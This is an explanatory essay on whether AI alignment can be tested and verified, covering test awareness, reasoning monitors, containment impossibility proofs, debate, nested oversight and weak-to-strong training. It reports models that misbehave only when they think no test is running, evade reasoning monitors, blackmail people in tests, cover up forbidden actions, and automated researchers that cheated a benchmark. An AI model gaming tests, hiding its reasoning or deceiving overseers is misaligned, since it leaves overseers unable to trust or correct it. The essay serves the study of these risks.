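A test of good behaviour is most informative if the model can't tell it from real life. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in a post, found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test. This makes good results harder to interpret, but it doesn't mean that the model was only pretending to behave, since it could recognise a test and still act as it would have anyway.

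Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *s* of the tests, the rate that testers see is

10% × (1 − *s*)

Suppose a model and its successor both misbehave 10% of the time, but never when they recognise that they are being tested. If the first model recognises half the tests, it will misbehave in 5% of them. If its successor recognises 95%, the figure will fall to 0.5%. The company could truthfully report a tenfold improvement in test results even though conduct in real use hadn't changed.

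More realistic tests would help, and AI could write them. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that automated auditors often produce unrealistic scenarios, and that the auditing systems companies use have largely failed against models that other researchers deliberately made hard to catch. They trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to be a better auditor. It came to match the much larger Opus 4.6, and its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0. Their first two attempts went wrong because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings when rewarded for them, and to announce conclusions it hadn't established when rewarded for finding planted faults.

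### Reasoning that reveals less

Reading a model's reasoning used to be a good way around this problem, because a model that suspected it was being tested would often write that down. But Pachocki warns that reading the reasoning is becoming less reliable, and he now expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how much people trust monitoring.

Evidence from the newest models supports his view. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was in some tests better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

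Safety methods, like good behaviour, have to carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. Anthropic's interpretability team is now concentrating on monitors that directly examine a model's internal activity. These might work better than monitors that read what a model writes, since it is presumably harder for a model to hide what it is thinking than to avoid writing it down. But a monitor that researchers develop on today's models will also have to work on later ones.

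### The optimistic and pessimistic readings

An optimist can point to a run of improvements. Claude models used to blackmail people in tests, but Opus 4.5 never did in the same tests. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor, and it passed OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face attack, which Sol often failed. Researchers found each problem in a model too weak to do irreparable harm, they identified some of the causes, and the next model was better. If this continues, progress may come through a long series of small leaps rather than one frightening one.

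Some of these improvements are probably real. The benefits of ethical advice showed up in an audit that looked very different from the training, which is hard to explain if the model had just memorised the right answers. The result on the Hugging Face test is less convincing, because OpenAI wrote the test after the attack, when it knew exactly which failure to fix. The blackmail experiments show that a model can do well on a familiar kind of test without improving elsewhere.

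Lindsey writes that, in real use, Claude and other AI systems have attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Good test results haven't prevented this, but we can't say whether models are getting worse without knowing how often it happens. Even a model that misbehaves in only one of every ten million jobs will cause 100 incidents over a billion jobs.

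The pessimist's main point is that none of these systems could have taken over the world, so none has ever had to turn down the chance. According to the argument from a single critical attempt, how a system behaves when it has that chance is what matters. Kutasov and colleagues agree that blackmail by today's models would not be catastrophic, and say it remains to be seen whether their methods will keep working. A superintelligence might behave perfectly in every situation before then because it was good, or because behaving well was the best policy while people could still switch it off.

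I would expect these two readings to come apart in the next few generations of models, if companies collect the right data.

The optimistic view gains support if researchers predict in writing how a new model will behave in unfamiliar situations before they train it, and outside auditors find the predictions correct several times in a row. It also gains support if the rate of misbehaviour in real use falls along with the rate in tests, and if finished models show no more reward-seeking as companies do more reinforcement learning.

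The pessimistic reading would gain support if misbehaviour returned whenever tests became more realistic. It would gain equally strong support if the gap that Højmark and colleagues measured kept growing in models that had been through full safety training, or if each generation needed new methods because the old ones had stopped working.

Researchers could also study large jumps in capability without waiting for a superintelligence. They could take a training method developed on a two-year-old model, apply it unchanged to the strongest model available, and measure how much of the benefit remains. Companies normally improve their methods with every model, so their record shows how well people can fix problems as they go, but gives little evidence of how well a method would work on a system far more capable than the one it was made for.

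Good results in weaker systems would not satisfy someone who thinks the final step to superintelligence is fundamentally different from earlier ones. The most plausible reason for thinking so is that a strong enough model can tell a real opportunity to misbehave from a test, but models may well acquire that ability long before they could take over anything. If they still behave well in real use once they can reliably tell the difference, there is much less reason to expect the final step to be different. Their behavior might instead get worse at about that point, which would warn people while they could still act.

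## Whether people can verify a system far more capable than they are

If lessons from weaker systems don't carry over, people will have to check the superintelligence itself. This may be possible because checking is often easier than doing. For example, someone who could never crack a safe can tell whether a combination opens it. Some theorists think they have proved that the important questions about a superintelligence are not easy to check in this way. Other researchers are trying to make more of those questions easy to check, usually with help from AI.

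### Rice's theorem and the harming problem

Rice's theorem, proved by the mathematician Henry Rice in 1953, concerns yes-or-no questions about what computer programs do. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single method can answer the question correctly for every program. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever print the letter X. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a program is shorter than 100 lines, because that question is about the program's text and can be answered by counting lines.

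The theorem builds on Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. If a perfect predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no perfect predictor can exist.

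Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this to AI, in an argument that a journal published in 2021. They imagine a checker that reads any program and its input and always decides correctly whether running it would harm people. Then they take an arbitrary program *T* and build a new one from it:

1. Run *T*.
2. If *T* stops, harm people.

Running *T* is only a calculation, so the new program harms people exactly when *T* stops. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem for every *T*, which is impossible, so the checker can't exist. The argument assumes that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run and could take at least one harmful action.

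Both assumptions are reasonable, but Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping the superintelligence whenever it would do harm and letting it run whenever it wouldn't. A checker that always stopped it would prevent all harm but fail this definition, because it would also block harmless runs. They prove that no checker can be both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive. Their proof doesn't establish how useful a perfectly safe checker could be.

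### Systems that rewrite themselves

A superintelligence might also change its own code, so a check of one version may not hold for the next. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to prove that nobody can avoid this problem.

The first part of the argument is that no method for verifying systems that stay the same can always be right, always reach a verdict and always finish in a reasonable time. If the possible inputs are unlimited, Rice's theorem rules out such a method. If the machine and its surroundings are finite, someone could in principle check every possibility, but it might take far too long, just as nobody can examine all of the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions in chess. A separate theorem from 1950 rules out a single method that covers every finite machine.

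The second part introduces a fixed rule that turns each version of a system into the next. The next version's behavior must depend only on the present version's behavior, and the rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. (There is also a technical condition on programs that never produce any output.) Under these assumptions, no method can determine for every system whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety. This again follows from Rice's theorem, because whether a program stays safe through the next rewrite depends only on the program's behavior.

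Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. This goes further than the theorem, because the lack of a method for all changing systems doesn't rule out a proof about one of them. For example, a program whose every new version prints one more digit of pi never stops changing, yet anyone can prove that no version will ever print a word.

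Gumbau Mezquita also argues that putting one AI in charge of another doesn't help. An overseer weaker than the system can check only some of its behaviour, so the system could misbehave where the overseer isn't looking, while an overseer strong enough to see everything would be another general AI that somebody had to check. The argument about weaker overseers assumes that they only watch what the system does on a limited number of inputs. An overseer that can read the code may do much better, as with the water tank, where a one-paragraph proof covers all future time. But nobody can read the weights of a modern AI model that way, so the argument fairly describes how people check AI today.

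Gumbau Mezquita accepts that none of this shows that any particular system is unsafe. The theorem also doesn't apply if developers let an AI make only a small, approved set of changes to itself, although the AI would then improve itself less.

### What a gatekeeper can guarantee

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a situation closer to how people use AI agents. An AI writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides whether each may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules, can read the code and has unlimited time. However, the programs may run forever, and the gatekeeper must back every verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check. There are three possible rules:

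| Rule | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

The forbidden action in the paper is opening a safe. Seeing a program open it proves that the program can take the forbidden action, but a program that has run for a year without opening it may still do so tomorrow. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which hasn't been proved or disproved.

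For any reliable set of rules, Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that those rules can't approve. The program searches for evidence that would get it approved and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the rules would approve a program that opens the safe. Reliable rules can't do that, so the program never finds the evidence and never opens the safe.

A time limit on programs makes all three rules checkable, but checking can be slow. A program can use its time to run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore sometimes take about as long as the whole time limit, so it might as well run the program in a sealed test environment.

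Programs like these are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. This result offers little reassurance about a superintelligence, which might well write programs to fool its gatekeeper.

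But a gatekeeper can refuse every program it can't clear. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The verifier for small extensions to an operating system's core already works this way, and it rejects some safe programs along with the dangerous ones. An AI can't get past such a gatekeeper by writing a program that can't be checked. The theorem therefore limits how useful a strict gatekeeper can be, rather than how safe. It also assumes that people have already defined the forbidden action, which they can do for opening a safe but not yet for harm in general.

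### Programs built to be checked

The main reply to all three arguments is that nobody needs a method that works for every program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but points out that developers could start with parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They could build an unlimited number of different systems this way. Civil engineers also have no method for judging every possible steel structure, but they only need to build bridges they can analyse.

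A problem with no general solution can still be solved in many particular cases. To show how hard their problem was, Alfonseca and colleagues described "busy beavers", tiny programs that do as much as possible before stopping. At the time, nobody could tell whether about 40 programs with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case of that size with a computer-checked proof. No general method for telling whether a program will stop can exist, but people no longer need one for programs that small.

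Melo and colleagues also describe a simple filter, a second program that would judge each output as it appears and replace any it rejects with a harmless one, regardless of the network's goals. This is an alternative to testing the network on every possible input, which is hopeless because even a 1,000-bit input has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

Alfonseca and colleagues rejected formal verification because they think it works for restricted problems such as train scheduling, but not for an AI that must take in the state of the world to end epidemics or poverty. This is a serious practical objection, but they don't prove it. The filter has a related difficulty, since somebody has to write the judge. The impossibility theorems therefore don't settle whether people can verify a superintelligence. That depends on whether someone can build one in a form people can check, or find another way to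 judge what it does.

### Debate between AI systems

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. One of the best-developed is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for opposite answers, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. If lying is harder than exposing a lie, as its proponents hope, both AIs should learn to be honest.

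For example, one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong result. The author defends the function step by step, until they disagree only about how one piece of borrowed code behaves. The author cites the documentation for that code, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can look up the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

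In theory this makes a weak judge extremely powerful. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, and such a method is said to take polynomial time. A judge limited to polynomial time can do the following:

| Help available | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| None | P, the questions with an efficient method of solution |
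| One AI that supplies an answer with evidence | NP, the questions where a yes answer has evidence that is quick to check, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution |
| Two AIs that debate, both playing perfectly | PSPACE, the questions that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory can answer, however long it takes |

A calculation of about a million steps shows how debate reaches PSPACE. The first AI states the final result and what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point. If the result is false, the first or second half must contain an error. The other AI picks the half it disputes, and the first AI states what the memory contained halfway through that half. They repeat this, and after 20 rounds only one step is left, which the judge checks. Each extra round doubles the length of the calculation the judge can settle, so 100 rounds are enough for 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

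Perfect play is a strong assumption, because the honest AI may have to carry out all 2¹⁰⁰ steps to know where the error is. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest AI can win with a reasonable amount of work, even if its opponent does far more. But under these rules, someone must write out the entire argument in a form people could judge. In the programming example, that would mean documenting how every piece of code works.

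### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The shorter kind of debate has another weakness, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest AI can break a false claim into parts so that both sides know one part is wrong but neither can work out which.

Multiplying two enormous primes produces a number that a quick test can show isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. In a debate about such a number, a dishonest AI could claim that it is prime, divide all the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. This must be false for at least one range, but the honest AI has to guess which, and if it guesses wrong, the dishonest AI wins. The judge could run the quick test here, but most important questions don't have one. A superintelligence seeking approval for a dangerous microbe could hide the crucial mistake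 anywhere in a 40,000-page argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest AI doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability. The prover then has to identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

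In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten statements a 90% chance of being true and still give a 100% chance that at least one is false. These estimates are consistent, and the prover can't show that any of them is unreasonable without finding a factor, so a dishonest prover gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this in general without doing too much more work than the prover.

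Unfortunately, the estimator can defeat some honest arguments in the same way. If the number really were prime, an honest prover using the same ten ranges would lose too. The method therefore works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a limited doubt about the conclusion. If *ε* is the largest chance that any one part is wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong must be at most

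*ρ* × *ε*

where *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. If two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be true has a *ρ* of 10.

The work of judging a fragile argument grows quickly as the debate gets deeper. If the debate goes down *d* levels, an honest prover can count on a score of 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1). With five levels, that is about one in 4,000 when *ρ* is 4 and one in a million when *ρ* is 10. To keep dishonest provers below that score, the estimator's work has to grow at least with the square of *ρ*^(*d* + 1), which is the square of about 4,000 or a million in these examples. The work also grows about eightfold with every extra part in each step, so a step can have only a few parts.

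Debate rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safer than accepting wrong ones. But many good arguments, including most mathematical proofs, are unstable because they are long chains in which every link matters. Computers can already check those proofs, so debate may be most useful for questions where a lot of imperfect evidence points the same way. Even experts writing about how to check arguments can miss a flaw in their own. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability wrongly in an earlier version of their paper and had to correct its main theorem.

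### A safety case based on debate

The mathematics assumes a judge who evaluates the last small question reliably. Experiments with real judges have given mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an early study that found no benefit from debate on questions about short stories, and a 2023 study that found debate made judges more accurate. The 2023 researchers attributed the difference partly to longer debates and to letting the judge ask questions. Their judges also couldn't read the story, whereas the earlier judges could read it briefly.

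Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate has helped in experiments where the debaters have information the judge lacks, but that this benefit has not carried over to cases where they know little or nothing more than the judge. This limitation is worrying because a superintelligence would often have the same facts as its judges but reason about them far better.

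Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, nevertheless set out what a safety case built on debate would look like. Their system is a slightly superhuman AI that does AI research inside a company. One copy answers questions but can't run code. Another works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper, and has its data centre reset. To show that this is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

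1. Training has made the system nearly as good at the debate game as it can be.
2. A system that good at the game gives dishonest or mistaken answers only rarely.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause a disaster in this setting.

The first claim fails if the AI deliberately avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. The second claim depends on people judging the final questions well enough, and on a debate method that defeats obfuscated arguments, which prover-estimator debate is meant to do. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case from the sketch today, but they are hopeful that better techniques could change that.

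The fourth claim matters most for superintelligence, because debate training limits how often a system errs but not how bad a single error can be. If one research paper in a thousand contains a false result, a company can find out and retrain the system, but it can't do that if one microbe in a thousand kills everyone. The sketch also assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman, so it is mainly an argument for trusting the AI that helps to prepare for superintelligence.

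*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in other dangerous industries, where engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify releasing a system they have already built. The debate sketch is partly an exception, because it starts with how to train the system and includes further training during use.

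### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues, who proposed a numerical limit on the risk of losing control, have tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen system becomes more capable. They had language models play four games, with one model as the overseer and another instructed to defeat it. They rated general ability in Elo points, the scale used for chess players, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every loss. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the other system is 400 points more capable:

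| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AIs is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks to have by far the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success rates fall further as the capability gap widens.

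These figures already include help from nested oversight, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. How much this helps depends on whether the game favours the overseer. Let *A* be the overseer's advantage in the game against an equally capable opponent, and *D* how much more capable the final system is, both in Elo points. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is

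[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))]ⁿ

For a system 1,000 points more capable, the formula gives:

| Overseer's advantage in the game | Success with one step | Best number of steps | Success with that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1 | 0.3% |
| 400 points | 3% | 5 | 25% |
| 800 points | 24% | 6 | 86% |

Nesting, which adds layers of oversight, can increase an overseer's advantage, but it can't help an overseer who starts without one. Developers would do better to look for kinds of oversight that favour the overseer than to add more layers. In three of the games in the experiments, more capable models improved faster as overseers than as opponents. Backdoor Code was the exception, which is troubling because AI already writes so much code.

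The formula relies on two optimistic assumptions: that the steps are independent, although one mistaken belief could pass through all of them, and that an AI that has passed one check can be trusted to make the next. On the other hand, the opponents were only role-playing, and the models are now old. These success rates are a first attempt at measurement and shouldn't be used to forecast what would happen with a superintelligence.

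### Weak-to-strong training

Debate tries to make the judge better. Another possibility is that a strong AI could learn the right behaviour even from a teacher that makes mistakes. OpenAI's Superalignment team tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), using a small model to represent people and a large one to represent superintelligence. The team trained the large model on the small model's labels, many of which were wrong.

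The team measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is how well the large model does when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 81% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a score of 0.7. A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would score zero.

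When GPT-4 was trained on standard language tasks with labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it recovered roughly half of the gap between that model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves with correct labels. A method that reinforced GPT-4's confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to close to 80%. Training on the weaker model's labels worked because GPT-4 could already do the tasks, and the labels only had to indicate what people wanted. But GPT-4 recovered only about a tenth of the gap when it was trained to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what alignment requires.

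The comparison with superintelligence is imperfect. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do these tasks, and nobody has written text that shows superhuman judgement. Researchers also knew the correct answers, so they could tell when the student had improved on its teacher. People would be able to see that a superintelligence disagreed with them, but not whether it was right.

### Automated alignment research

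Many companies hope AI will solve these problems, so people must be able to check its research. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical research, which people can check by experiment, from conceptual research, which they have to judge by thinking about the arguments. For example, researchers can test whether a monitor catches a model they have deliberately made deceptive, but whether it would catch a superintelligence is largely a conceptual question because nobody can safely run the experiment.

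Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating empirical work, since people have long experience checking experiments. He suggests automating it first and using the results to build AIs that people have better reasons to trust with conceptual questions. People could also check both an AI's conclusion and how the AI reached it.

Weak-to-strong training is a convenient test of this idea because progress can be scored. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, describes such a trial. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

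The result is impressive, but it didn't carry over well. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks but only 47% on coding. Anthropic also tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training systems and found no statistically significant improvement.

Some of the copies also cheated. One had the student choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was usually correct, without consulting the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the right answers. Anthropic noticed the cheating and discounted these results. People could recognise it because they knew exactly what the score was supposed to measure. That would be less clear for a theory of how trained behaviour generalises.

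Even good checkers may not have time to check everything. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to verify it. If agents produce 1,000 research papers a day and ten people can each check two, 98% of the papers go unchecked. Using AI to check the rest may create false confidence, because similar AIs tend to have similar blind spots and may agree when they are wrong. Catalini and colleagues also worry about a shortage of future checkers, since people learn to judge research by doing the routine parts of it, which AI takes over first. Their argument is based on an economic model rather than measurements, but nothing in the trial at Anthropic contradicts it.

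Conceptual research is even harder to verify, because people judge it poorly even when they have time. Other researchers apparently missed the flaw in Harms's formula for corrigibility, and an AI might have found it. Researchers could test whether AIs can find such flaws by giving them old arguments with known flaws, along with sound ones, and measuring how often they tell the two apart. None of the arguments could be in the AIs' training data. A high score would be good evidence that an AI can find flaws, but the AI could still choose not to mention one.
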